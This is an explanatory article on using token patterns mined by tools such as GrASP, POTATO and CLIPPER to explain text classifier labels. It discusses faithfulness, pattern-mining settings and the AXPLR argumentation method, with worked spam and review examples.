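# Token patterns as explanations of text classifier decisions, and their limits

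## What a token pattern is and how it can explain a label

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for a text message, or positive or negative for a film review. Large language models fine-tuned (trained further) on one task are now widely used as classifiers, for example in spam filtering, content moderation and sentiment analysis. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each prediction of such a model is only a label. The label does not show what in the text led to it.

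A token pattern is one way to explain a classifier's label. It is a short, readable template, such as "a positive word, then a determiner, then a proper noun", that matches stretches of text. If the pattern matches a message that the classifier has labelled spam, a program can display the pattern and the matching words as the reason for the label. Whether they are actually the reason depends on where the pattern came from and what the classifier does with the text.

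### One pattern and three messages

The template above comes from *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a software library that extracts patterns from text. The paper illustrates the template with three messages from a public collection of SMS spam. The first includes the words "You are awarded a SiPix Digital Camera", the second offers a chance to "WIN a FREE Bluetooth Headset", and the third includes "Free! Call The Mobile Update". The messages share few words, yet most people would put them in the same category.

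To find what the messages share, a program first splits each one into tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. It then gives every token a set of readable attributes: its text in lower case, its lemma (dictionary form), its part of speech, its hypernyms (more general terms, as "food" is for "pizza"), the type of entity it names, its syntactic role, and whether a lexicon lists it as a positive or a negative word. For example, the token "awarded" has the lemma "award", is a verb, and is listed as a positive word. The token "a" is a determiner, like "the", and "SiPix" is a proper noun.

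A sequential pattern is an ordered list of positions, each requiring one or more attributes, with a limit on the gaps between matched tokens. In the library's notation, the spam pattern is `[[SENTIMENT:pos], [POS:det], [POS:propn]]`, which has three positions with one required attribute each. The tokens in a text that satisfy a pattern are its match. "Awarded a SiPix" is a match without gaps. In the Bluetooth message, the matched tokens are "WIN", "a" and "Bluetooth", and "FREE" falls in a gap. In the third message, "Free", "The" and "Mobile" match, with an exclamation mark and "Call" between the first two. A position can also require several attributes of the same token. For example, `[[HYPERNYM:nutriment, POS:NOUN]]` matches nouns that name a kind of nourishment, such as "lunch" and "dessert".

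A pattern with required attribute sets $A_1, \dots, A_k$ matches a text whose tokens have attribute sets $T_1, \dots, T_n$ if there are positions $i_1 < \dots < i_k$ such that $A_j \subseteq T_{i_j}$ for every $j$ and the number of skipped tokens, $i_k - i_1 + 1 - k$, is within the limit. For the three messages, that number is 0, 1 and 2, so all three match with a limit of two.

Requiring a pattern's elements to appear in order and close together can make the pattern more accurate. In *GrASP*, the earlier paper that introduced the algorithm behind the library, Shnarch, Levy and colleagues (2017) required the whole match to fall within a window of ten tokens. They used patterns to find sentences that state a claim about a debate topic, and on average 41.7% of the five sentences ranked highest for a topic were claims. That figure fell by 7.6 points when they let the elements occur in any order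 and by 10.3 points when they removed the window.

### Counting matches against labels

Whether a text matches a pattern doesn't depend on the text's label. "I love the Beatles" matches all three positions of the SiPix pattern, but a friend might well have sent it. The library reports three figures to show how closely a pattern is associated with a label. Coverage is the share of texts in a stated set that the pattern matches. Precision is the share of the matched texts that have the label. Recall is the share of the texts with the label that the pattern matches. For example, if a collection holds 1,000 messages, 200 of them spam, and the pattern matches 50 messages, 45 of them spam, then its coverage is 5%, its precision is 90% and its recall is 22.5%.

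These figures use gold labels, which human annotators assigned. The classifier outputs predicted labels, which can differ from the gold ones. If the classifier labels only 40 of the 50 matched messages spam, the pattern has a precision of 90% for gold spam and 80% for predicted spam. Only the 80% figure depends on the classifier. A precision figure is therefore of little use for understanding what a classifier does unless we know which labels and texts it was computed from.

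### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for a classifier's output on one text, while a global explanation describes its behaviour in general. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) illustrates the difference with a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of simple questions. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one text takes through it is a local one. Similarly, a list of patterns may serve as a global explanation of a classifier, and the words that one pattern matches in a message can serve as a local explanation of that message's label.

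The path through the tree is also an inherent explanation, because it comes straight from the workings of a model that people can read. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to an already trained model. Opaque models, such as deep neural networks, may need a post-hoc explanation.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge would then act on a reason that played no part in the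 prediction.

Token patterns seem especially prone to this mistake. The SiPix pattern is good news, then an article, then a brand name, which anyone who has received a few such messages recognises as a lure. It is therefore a plausible reason for the label "spam" even before anyone has looked at a classifier.

Reading an explanation directly off the model helps, but researchers disagree about how much. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni regard inherent explanations as faithful, and worry more that people will not find them plausible (a path of fifteen questions through a decision tree is hard to follow). Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs verification like any other. They cite attention, a component of neural networks that some researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. They also think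 perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must depart from it on some inputs. They would instead ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of texts. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, judge the tension between plausibility and faithfulness to be greater for these models than for older ones because of their architecture and size.

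### From hand-written templates to mined patterns

Patterns were first used in language processing to extract facts, not to explain classifiers. *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) starts with an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang". A reader who has never heard of a Bambara ndang will conclude from the construction "noun phrase, such as noun phrase" alone that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst found her first patterns by reading. She also sketched a way to find more by collecting pairs of terms related in this way, looking up places where they occur close together, and working out what those places have in common. She tried this by hand but did not automate it, mainly because the last step was underdetermined.

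The idea of a sequence with gaps came from retail data. In *Mining Sequential Patterns* (1995), Agrawal and Srikant looked for patterns in what customers buy or rent over time, such as *Star Wars*, then *The Empire Strikes Back*, then *Return of the Jedi*. A customer who rents other films in between still matches the pattern. Each element can be a set of items, and a customer's history contains a pattern if it meets the subset condition given above for tokens, without the limit on gaps. Their algorithms used no labels and kept patterns with enough support, meaning that a large enough share of customers matched them.

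In 2017, Shnarch and colleagues combined sequences, sets of attributes and labels in an algorithm called GrASP. It takes texts that contain some phenomenon and texts that do not, and keeps the patterns that best separate the two groups. They intended it for finding arguments, meaning sentences that make a claim or offer evidence for one. They then used the patterns as inputs to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features.

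Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues published their library paper at a language resources conference in June 2022. The paper is mainly about exploring data, but in two places they also treat patterns as explanations. They first say that the SiPix message is labelled spam because of the phrase "awarded a SiPix". Later they suggest that the readable patterns that match an example can explain the model's decision on it. The first explanation holds if the pattern itself is the classifier, so that any message that matches counts as spam, and they also mention this use. The later suggestion is about models in general, and the paper reports no test of whether a matching pattern explains a classifier's decision on a text.

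### Four relations between a pattern and a classifier

What the suggestion is worth depends on what connects the pattern to the classifier. There are four possibilities.

- (a) An algorithm mined the pattern from texts with gold labels, as GrASP does with the SMS messages, and the classifier had no part in it.
- (b) The classifier uses the pattern as a feature, so that a match enters into the computation of the label.
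- (c) An algorithm mined the pattern from the classifier's predictions or from its internal states.
- (d) A procedure found the pattern by querying the classifier with altered versions of one text, which is how anchors (sets of words that keep the predicted label with high probability when the other words change) come about.

A match with a pattern derived from gold labels is not enough to explain a classifier's decision. Two classifiers might both label the SiPix message spam, one because it reacts to good news followed by a brand name and the other because it only counts capital letters. The pattern matches in both cases, because a match depends only on the text. If the match alone explained the first classifier's decision, it would also have to explain the second's, and that explanation would be wrong. The pattern also matches when a classifier labels the message harmless, and then there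 is no spam label to explain.

A pattern can have high precision without being a valid reason for the label. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran GrASP on 20,000 hypotheses from a well-known dataset, half with the gold label "entailment" and half with "contradiction", and left out the premises. One pattern, a noun followed by a form of "be" and a word for being outside, had a precision of 97% for entailment. This pattern reflects a habit of the people who wrote the hypotheses and is not a valid reason for the label. *UNMASK* (2026) calls such a regularity a spurious pattern, meaning a superficial heuristic that correlates with the labels but is not logically necessary for the classification. Classifiers can exploit such cues. Earlier researchers found one that labelled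 67.0% of the examples correctly from the hypotheses alone, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. But the pattern's 97% precision does not show whether a given classifier uses it.

A rule that predicts the classifier's output is easy to mistake for one that predicts the gold label, because a good classifier's predictions mostly match the gold labels. Gao and colleagues fitted small sets of rules to the predictions of fine-tuned language models on six binary classification tasks, including SMS spam detection. The rules agreed with the classifier on 88.8% of unseen texts. When they refitted the rules' weights to the gold labels, agreement with the classifier was still 88.7%. The gap was somewhat wider on the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, where the original rules agreed with it 66.2% of the time and the refitted rules 63.7%. The comparison is limited because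 both versions used variables that the researchers had selected using the classifier's predictions. Still, the results show that an average over all texts can hide whether a rule follows the classifier or the annotators.

A pattern that the classifier uses as a feature is a much better candidate for explaining a label, but a match can still contribute little to the label or count against it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's example classifier labels the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" positive, although it matches a pattern, "nothing" followed by a positive word, that pulls the score towards negative. With language models, a rule can also be given as an instruction. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) proposes rules in plain English that serve as both the classifier's prompt and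 the explanation for its user. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard at least, one must then check whether the model followed a particular rule on a particular text.

The usual evidence for patterns mined from predictions is fidelity, which is how often a surrogate, the simpler model or rule set fitted to imitate the classifier, gives the same output as the classifier. The 88.8% that Gao and colleagues report is a fidelity score, so their rules and the classifier disagree on about one text in nine. Even perfect fidelity would show only that the outputs agree. Inferring the classifier's reasons from that agreement requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two spam classifiers above are a small counterexample, because they would never disagree on a collection where every prize message is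 also full of capitals. Rules over internal states have a further connection to the classifier, but that connection alone does not establish that the classifier combines those states as the rules do.

Running the classifier on altered versions of a text comes closest to testing its decision directly. The results support claims only about that text and the altered versions the researcher chose. The same words may also match in another message where the classifier treats them differently.

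## How GrASP mines patterns from labelled text

GrASP (greedy augmented sequential patterns) compares texts that contain some phenomenon (the positive set) with texts that don't (the negative set). It returns a ranked list of patterns that help distinguish the two sets.

In their 2017 paper, Shnarch, Levy and colleagues illustrate GrASP with claims about debate topics, such as "Opponents often argue that the open primary is unconstitutional" and "Prof. Smith suggested that affirmative action devalues the accomplishments of the chosen". These sentences share almost no words, but both fit the template "a noun, a verb of expressing, 'that', a noun related to the topic, a sentiment word".

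### Choosing an alphabet

GrASP first attaches attributes to every token. For "argue", these include the word itself, its verb tag, the hypernyms "present", "state" and "express", its place at the root of the sentence's parse tree, and a flag showing that it appears in a lexicon of words typical of claims. The hypernyms come from WordNet, a lexical database that links each sense of a word to more general ones. The hypernym "express" is useful here because it also covers "suggested", which the word "argue" would miss, and is more specific than the verb tag, which would match almost any sentence.

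GrASP then discards attributes that occur in fewer than 0.5% of the texts and ranks the rest by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a text has the attribute reduces uncertainty about its label. It goes down this ranking and skips any attribute whose normalised mutual information with one it has already chosen is above 0.5. This measure of correlation is 0 if the two attributes are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The first 100 attributes to pass form the alphabet from which GrASP builds all its patterns.

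The alphabet depends on the task. In the 2017 experiments, percentages scored very high for sentences that cite a study, and people and organisations ranked high for sentences that cite an expert. The alphabet for claims included none of these three entity types.

The correlation check keeps the list of patterns short, but it can remove a pattern that would make a good explanation. If "call" and phone numbers nearly always occur together in spam, GrASP may keep only the phone number pattern. The explanation for a message that contains both would then be the phone number, even if most people would have chosen "call".

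### Information gain on 1,000 messages

Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, from learning whether a text matches. If $Y$ is the label and $M$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, then

$$IG = H(Y) - P(M{=}1)\,H(Y \mid M{=}1) - P(M{=}0)\,H(Y \mid M{=}0),$$

where the entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$ is 1 bit for an even split between two labels and 0 if all the texts have the same label.

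Take 500 spam messages and 500 others, so that $H(Y) = 1$. Pattern A matches 100 spam messages and 10 others, and pattern B matches 300 spam messages and 100 others. The entropy is 0.440 among the 110 messages that match A and 0.993 among the 890 that don't. For B, the corresponding figures are 0.811 and 0.918. This gives

$$IG_A = 1 - 0.11 \times 0.440 - 0.89 \times 0.993 \approx 0.07,$$
$$IG_B = 1 - 0.40 \times 0.811 - 0.60 \times 0.918 \approx 0.12.$$

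| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for gold spam | 91% | 75% |
| Recall | 20% | 60% |
| Coverage | 11% | 40% |
| Information gain | 0.07 bits | 0.12 bits |

GrASP therefore ranks B above A. This makes sense for describing the whole collection, because B is informative about many more messages. But for a single message that matches both patterns, A is the safer reason to show, because one in eleven of its matches is not spam, compared with a quarter of B's. A's gain is low mainly because it leaves 890 messages almost as uncertain as before, which is irrelevant to a message that A matches.

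Both precision figures also depend on the even split between spam and other messages. Only about 13% of the messages in the SMS collection are spam, according to *Unsupervised Expressive Rules Provide Explainability and Assist Human Experts Grasping New Domains* (Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues, 2020). If A and B matched the same share of each class there as in the balanced sample, A's precision would fall to 60% and B's to 31%. In one of their studies, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues reduced the larger class to the size of the smaller one because an imbalance might bias precision towards the majority class. Balancing the classes is reasonable for mining, but the resulting precision shouldn't be shown to users as though it held for their inbox.

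Information gain also does not show which label a pattern favours. A pattern that matched 10 spam messages and 100 others would score the same 0.07 bits as A. The list can therefore include patterns that are evidence against spam, and a program that shows reasons for the label "spam" has to leave them out.

### Growing longer patterns

The attributes in the alphabet are the patterns of length one. GrASP extends a pattern either by adding a new position on the right or by adding another attribute to the last position. For example, the SiPix pattern starts as a positive word, and GrASP adds a determiner and then a proper noun to its right. For the pattern that matches nouns naming a kind of nourishment, GrASP instead adds an attribute to the only position.

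After each round, GrASP pools the old and new patterns, ranks them by information gain, drops the redundant ones with the same correlation check, and keeps the top 100. Each round adds one attribute, and the 2017 experiments stopped at five. The template above for claims needs six, so it is an illustration that those experiments could not have produced.

With 100 patterns and 100 attributes, the first round of growth produces up to 20,000 candidates. The paper's pseudocode, read literally, passes all of them to the next round, which would then produce up to four million. The paper's text describes a more practical algorithm, which is greedy because only the patterns that survive a round grow further.

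A greedy search can miss good patterns. Suppose "call" occurs in 200 spam messages and 200 others, and the same is true of phone numbers, but "call" followed by a phone number occurs only in spam. Each attribute has an information gain of zero on its own. If 100 other attributes score higher, neither enters the alphabet, and GrASP never tries the combination.

Growing longer patterns helped in the argument-mining experiments, where only 2.5% to 4% of the sentences were positive examples. Shnarch, Levy and colleagues compared a logistic regression that used the full patterns with one that used only the alphabet. With the full patterns, the share of positive examples among the five sentences ranked highest for each topic rose from 30.0% to 41.7% for claims, from 25.8% to 29.0% for expert evidence, and from 30.5% to 35.4% for study evidence. Among the top twenty, however, the alphabet alone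 did slightly better on study evidence (21.1% against 20.0%).

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues later ran the library on 4,065 pairs of a topic and a sentence, labelled for whether the sentence is valid evidence on the topic. Some of the patterns reflect how people report research. A number followed by "study" matches "one study" and "a 25 year longitudinal study", and a pattern combining a preposition, a verb and a kind of risk matches "in reducing the risk". The most indicative pattern was the single word "that", tagged as a preposition to distinguish it from the "that" in "that sentence". Experts already knew it as a sign of argumentative text, but its presence doesn't satisfactorily explain why a sentence counts as evidence, however high its information gain.

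### How the settings change the explanations

The library returns 100 patterns by default. A longer list can provide explanations for more texts, but the additional patterns rank lower.

The **minimum coverage** setting, off by default, removes patterns that match too small a share of the texts. It guards against flukes, such as a pattern with 100% precision that matches only three messages, all spam. It can also remove patterns that are good reasons for a label. For example, a minimum of 15% would delete pattern A and keep pattern B.

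By default, a match must fit within a window of ten tokens, so a pattern with three positions can skip up to seven. The message "Great, see you at the gym, Sam" then matches the SiPix pattern through "Great", "the" and "Sam". A limit of two gaps overrides the window and rules out this match, and the remaining matches look more like phrases. With a limit of one, the pattern would no longer match "Free! Call The Mobile", one of the messages it was supposed to explain.

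**The ranking criterion.** A user can replace information gain with $F_\beta$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

A value of $\beta$ below 1 gives more weight to precision. Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which they say they chose "without any deep thought". At $\beta = 0.5$, pattern B still scores higher than A, by 0.71 to 0.53, but at $\beta = 0.1$ A scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.75. The order changes at about $\beta = 0.26$, so a setting meant to favour precision can still rank the weaker reason first.

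**Removing specialised patterns.** Suppose A is a stricter version of B, so every message that matches A also matches B. The normalised mutual information between them is only about 0.2, so both pass the correlation check. But the library also has an optional function that removes a pattern if the list contains a more general one. According to the documentation by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, one mode does this regardless of the patterns' scores, so it would remove A. The other removes the stricter pattern only if it scores lower on a measure the user picks, so it would keep A if that measure were precision.

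A user can add a custom attribute to GrASP by writing one function that assigns it to tokens and another that describes it in words. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this with a lexicon of argumentative words and obtained a pattern that matches "Evidence suggests that" and "data indicate that". They also suggest attributes for proteins and drugs in biomedical texts. Such attributes let a pattern use the vocabulary of a field, but readers of the explanation may never have seen the underlying list, and without it they can't tell exactly which words count as "an argumentative word".

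**Hypernym levels.** The library goes up only three levels in WordNet from a token's own sense, to keep out terms that are too abstract to understand, such as "psychological feature" and "entity". For "restaurant", it includes "building", "structure" and "artifact". But abstract terms can capture real regularities. In the 2020 paper, a pattern made of a preposition, a kind of psychological feature and a kind of causal agent matched "for instance, several teenagers" and "as a matter of fact, women", both of which introduce a premise. The pattern is good for finding premises, but users would need a translation to understand it.

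### Errors from taggers and word senses

Patterns are only as reliable as their attributes. The library takes parts of speech and entity types from spaCy, a language-processing package, and picks WordNet senses with a method from 1986. In the documentation's sample output for the sentence "This was the worst restaurant I have ever had the misfortune of eating at," the token "eating" has the hypernyms "corrode", "damage" and "change", because the library picked the sense in which acid eats at metal. In another sample, the "Kingdom" of "United Kingdom" is tagged as a taxonomic group, as in the animal kingdom.

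Such an error can easily end up in an explanation. Suppose "eating" is more common in bad restaurant reviews than in good ones, and the program often gives it the wrong sense. "A type of damage" would then be an informative attribute, and GrASP could put it in the list. A user would read that a review is negative because it mentions a type of damage, when the reviewer only mentioned eating.

A user could not detect the mistake from the pattern's precision, because the same program tags the texts for mining and for matching, so the attribute may well predict the label even though its name is wrong. The choice of sense also depends on the surrounding words, so the pattern might match "eating" in one review and not in the next, and a user could not see why.

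A screenshot from a user study by Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues shows a similar error. In the explanation for calling a message spam, one pattern matches the token "750" as a descriptive word, with "happy" given as an example, and another matches it as a number. Displaying the matched words next to the pattern, as this study did, at least lets users catch such errors. Leaving out hypernyms would avoid the word-sense errors but lose many of the generalisations that distinguish GrASP from a list of keywords.

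### Mining without labels

GrASP needs labelled texts, which someone new to a collection may not have. GrASP lite, the variant in the 2020 paper, uses the collection itself in place of the positive set and calls it the foreground. It replaces the negative set with a background in which the categories of interest should be rarer. The background can be general English, for which the researchers used 50,000 news sentences. Alternatively, a clustering algorithm can divide the collection, with one cluster as the foreground and the rest as the background.

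The choice of background makes a big difference to precision. On comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 12% were attacks, patterns mined against news identified attacks with 12% precision, no better than calling every comment an attack. Splitting the collection into clusters raised precision to 54%, with 38% recall. For SMS spam, the split gave 93% precision and 73% recall, compared with 51% and 79% for the news background.

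To get these results, the researchers imitated an expert going through the list by using 100 labelled messages from the SMS collection to select the patterns that best fitted the category. A version of GrASP lite came first in 14 of the 26 categories they tested. A clustering method based on single words did better on news topics, where vocabulary alone is a strong signal.

GrASP lite did only modestly well on terms-of-service documents, where the target category was unfair clauses. One of the researchers read through the patterns and found that many were about what customers agree to, may do and must do. Patterns describe whatever separates the two sets of texts, which may not be what the user had in mind. This is also true when the texts are labelled. If someone mined spam messages against news articles, many of the patterns would probably be about how people write text messages.

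### Patterns over graphs and weighted rules

GrASP treats a text as a sequence, so it has to approximate grammatical relations by word order and distance. *POTATO* (Kovács, Gémes and colleagues, 2022) instead represents each sentence as a graph of its syntax or meaning. A pattern is a smaller graph that must occur within the sentence's graph, however far apart the words are in the text. The system trains decision trees on the labelled texts, ranks small subgraphs by importance and suggests them as patterns. A person then accepts, edits or rejects them. Rules can also contain negated patterns, so users can write exceptions.

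The task in the worked example is to find sentences in which the first of two marked entities moves towards the second. The top suggested pattern is the word "into" with the second entity as its object, which has a precision of 76.2% and a recall of 62.8% on the training data. The user can add a condition on how the first entity relates to "into", which raises precision to 85.3% and lowers recall to 41.0%. The pattern still wrongly matches "The lungs are divided into lobes". The system can then replace the unspecified verb with a list of verbs for which the pattern is precise, such as "drop", "import" and "pour". On held-out sentences, the final pattern has a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 21.9%. At each step, the user chooses to match fewer sentences so that a match is a more reliable reason for the label.

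Another approach, neural inductive logic programming, learns logical rules with a neural network. Kovács and colleagues cite 2020 work by Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues that learns formulas of first-order logic over semantic representations of sentences. Related methods give each rule a weight, which raises the chance that a sentence satisfying the rule gets the label. Training can then adjust many rules together, whereas GrASP scores each pattern separately.

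However, the weights make the result harder to read. According to *HEIDL* (2019), people are much better at interpreting logical expressions than weighted ones. That system therefore converts the weighted model into a plain set of rules, which is easier to use as an explanation because any one matching rule is enough to assign the label.

### Rules written by language models

More recent work uses a language model to search for rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER. In each round, a program draws a sample of labelled examples and prompts a language model to write one rule as code. The program then scores the rule on the whole training set and reduces the weight of the examples that the rule classifies correctly, so that later samples concentrate on the others. The finished classifier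 is a weighted set of rules that runs without a language model.

A rule's weight is $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the weighted shares of the training set that are positive and negative matches, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If all 1,000 messages in the earlier example count equally, pattern A gets a weight of 1.13 and pattern B gets 0.55, so a match with A moves the score about twice as far as a match with B. CLIPPER takes this formula from an older rule learner, SLIPPER, which searches for rules roughly by maximising $\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}$. B scores slightly higher than A on that measure, at 0.23 against 0.22, so a method that gives A more weight may still find B first.

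Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two spam datasets, including the SMS collection, and three sets of reviews. Its average error was substantially lower than SLIPPER's and that of the best conventional method they tried. It also did better than RuleChef at sorting bank customers' queries by intent. RuleChef is another system from 2026 in which a language model writes rules and then revises them to fix their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues did not compare CLIPPER with GrASP. CLIPPER's rules for text test for words or use regular expressions, which describe strings of characters, so they avoid the word-sense errors above, but regular expressions can be hard to read for anyone who doesn't program.

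The researchers attribute CLIPPER's advantage to background knowledge, and support this with an experiment on tabular data in which they replaced meaningful names with arbitrary identifiers. This knowledge also has a drawback for explanations. A language model has already learned what spam tends to look like, so its rules will probably sound sensible whether or not they capture what is distinctive about a particular dataset. Scoring every rule on the full training set is a useful check, but it only tests the rule against the labels.

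In CLIPPER, anyone can run a rule's code to see whether it matches. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* instead uses plain-English rules, and a language model reads each text with one rule at a time and decides whether the rule applies. This allows rules that no list of token attributes could express, such as a condition on the overall tone of a peer review. But each match is a model's judgement, so a user who doubts it cannot check it by looking for the matching words.

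## Classifiers that use patterns as their features

The case for calling a pattern an explanation of a label is strongest when the classifier computes the label from pattern matches. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni studied one such classifier, pattern-based logistic regression. They ran GrASP on the training texts to get 100 or 200 patterns, then trained a logistic regression to learn how much each pattern should count for or against a label. They used a regression because GrASP has no rule for a text that matches several patterns with conflicting labels.

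### From matches to a probability

Suppose there are $d$ patterns and two labels, positive and negative. For each text, the feature $f_i$ is 1 if the text matches pattern $i$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier then computes

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_d f_d + b,$$

where training on gold labels sets the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$. The predicted label is positive if $z$ is at least 0, which means a probability of at least 50%. Each match multiplies the odds of the positive label by $e^{w_i}$, so a weight of 1.2 more than triples them and a weight of -0.9 cuts them to about 41%.

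The classifier's only information about a text is which patterns it matches. Two texts that match the same patterns get the same probability, however else they differ, and a text that matches no pattern gets its label from the bias alone. The prediction therefore certainly depends on the patterns, but it is hard to describe what several of them do together.

The paper tests the classifier on three collections. The classifier correctly labelled 97.5% of SMS messages as spam or not spam, 83.6% of clothing reviews as positive or negative, and 85.3% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Another simple classifier, which used single words, was more accurate on the hotel reviews, at 89.1%.

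### Why the largest contribution can mislead

Take the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." In the paper's illustration, it matches four patterns:

| Pattern | Matched words | Contribution to $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing", closely followed by a positive word | "nothing better" | -0.9 |
| "nothing" | "nothing" | -0.4 |
| a positive word | "better" | 1.2 |
| "hot", closely followed by "sausages" | "hot sausages" | 0.5 |

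With a bias of -0.1, the sum is $z = -0.9 - 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.3$. The probability of the positive label is 0.574, so the classifier labels the sentence positive by a small margin.

The obvious way to explain this label is to rank the matched patterns by their contribution to it, $w_i f_i$ for a positive label and $-w_i f_i$ for a negative one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this a flat explanation. Here, "better" comes first with 1.2, and "hot sausages" comes second with a much smaller contribution.

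Every number on this list is correct, but the first entry is misleading. The classifier has a separate pattern for a positive word after "nothing", with a weight of -0.9, and "nothing" itself has a weight of -0.4. Added to the first entry's 1.2, these give -0.1, so "nothing better" counts slightly against the positive label. The label is positive because of "hot sausages".

The flat list is misleading because it presents overlapping patterns as independent. Any text with a positive word after "nothing" also contains a positive word and the word "nothing". The weight of -0.9 therefore always applies together with the other two, and any one of the three alone is a poor guide to how the classifier scores the phrase.

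Overlap can even make a pattern appear to favour the wrong label. Suppose a spam classifier gives a weight of 3 to "free", 3 to "call", and -1 to "free" closely followed by "call", because 6 would be too much for a message with both. A message that contains "free call" gets 5 in total, more than either word would give it alone. But the flat list would accurately show -1 for "free call", and nearly everyone would think that "free call" is evidence against spam.

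### Turning patterns into arguments

The paper's remedy is a method called AXPLR, which also appears in a doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration* (2021). AXPLR borrows from computational argumentation, a field that represents debates as graphs in which arguments attack or support each other.

AXPLR first turns each matched pattern into an argument. The sign of the pattern's weight determines which label the argument supports, and the size of the weight is the argument's base score. The bias becomes a default argument. In the example, "nothing better" (0.9), "nothing" (0.4) and the default (0.1) support the negative label, while "better" (1.2) and "hot sausages" (0.5) support the positive one.

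AXPLR then links two patterns if one is more specific than the other. A pattern is more specific than another if every text that matches it also matches the other, but not the other way round. "Nothing better" is more specific than both "nothing" and "better", while "hot sausages" is neither more nor less specific than the others. A link is a support if both patterns are arguments for the same label and an attack if they are arguments for different labels. If a third pattern lies between two others in specificity, AXPLR links each of them to the third but not to each other.

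Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni were unsure which way the links should point, so they defined two versions. In the top-down version, specific patterns attack or support more general ones, and the most general patterns attack or support the default argument. In the bottom-up version, general patterns attack or support more specific ones, and the most specific patterns attack or support the default argument.

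AXPLR next computes a strength for each argument. If $\tau(a)$ is the base score of argument $a$, its strength is

$$\sigma(a) = \tau(a) + \sum_{b \text{ supports } a} \frac{\sigma(b)}{\nu(b)} - \sum_{b \text{ attacks } a} \frac{\sigma(b)}{\nu(b)},$$

where $\nu(b)$ is the number of arguments that $b$ attacks or supports. An argument with several targets thus divides its strength equally among them.

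In the top-down version, nothing acts on "nothing better" or "hot sausages", so they keep their strengths of 0.9 and 0.5. "Nothing better" has two targets and passes 0.45 to each, as a support for "nothing" and an attack on "better":

$$\sigma(\text{nothing}) = 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85$$
$$\sigma(\text{better}) = 1.2 - 0.45 = 0.75$$
$$\sigma(\text{default}) = 0.1 + 0.85 - 0.75 - 0.5 = -0.3$$

In the bottom-up version, "nothing" and "better" keep their base scores and act on "nothing better", which then acts on the default together with "hot sausages":

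$$\sigma(\text{nothing better}) = 0.9 + 0.4 - 1.2 = 0.1$$
$$\sigma(\text{default}) = 0.1 + 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.3$$

The default argument initially supported the negative label, so a strength of -0.3 means the classifier favors the positive label by a margin of 0.3, exactly as in the regression.

Negative strengths are confusing to read, so AXPLR's last step moves any argument with a negative strength to the other label and relabels its links to match. The default becomes an argument for the positive label with a strength of 0.3. In the invented spam example, the bottom-up version would give "free call" a strength of $1 - 3 - 3 = -5$ as an argument against spam, and this step would turn it into an argument for spam with a strength of 5.

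The paper checks the resulting graphs against eleven properties researchers have proposed for such graphs. One is that an argument with attackers and no supporters should end up with a strength below its base score. The graphs satisfy three properties before the final step and nine after it. The other two require stronger attackers to weaken their targets more and stronger supporters to strengthen theirs more. The graphs don't satisfy these two because a strong argument with many targets may pass less to each than a weaker argument with only one.

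The simplest display, which the paper calls shallow, lists only the patterns that act directly on the default. A deep display lets the user expand each of these to see the patterns that act on it. For the sausage sentence, the alternatives are:

| | For the positive label | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | "better" 1.2, "hot sausages" 0.5 | "nothing better" 0.9, "nothing" 0.4 |
| Top-down, shallow | "better" 0.75, "hot sausages" 0.5 | "nothing" 0.85 |
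| Bottom-up, shallow | "hot sausages" 0.5 | "nothing better" 0.1 |

Only the bottom-up version fixes the problem that motivated the method. The top-down version weakens "better" but still puts it first.

Such overlaps are common. The average test text had 8 to 13 links between patterns, depending on the collection, so the flat list and AXPLR will usually differ. But neither can fix a badly named feature. In one of the paper's hotel reviews, for example, the evidence that the review is genuine includes the word "reception", described as "a type of touch".

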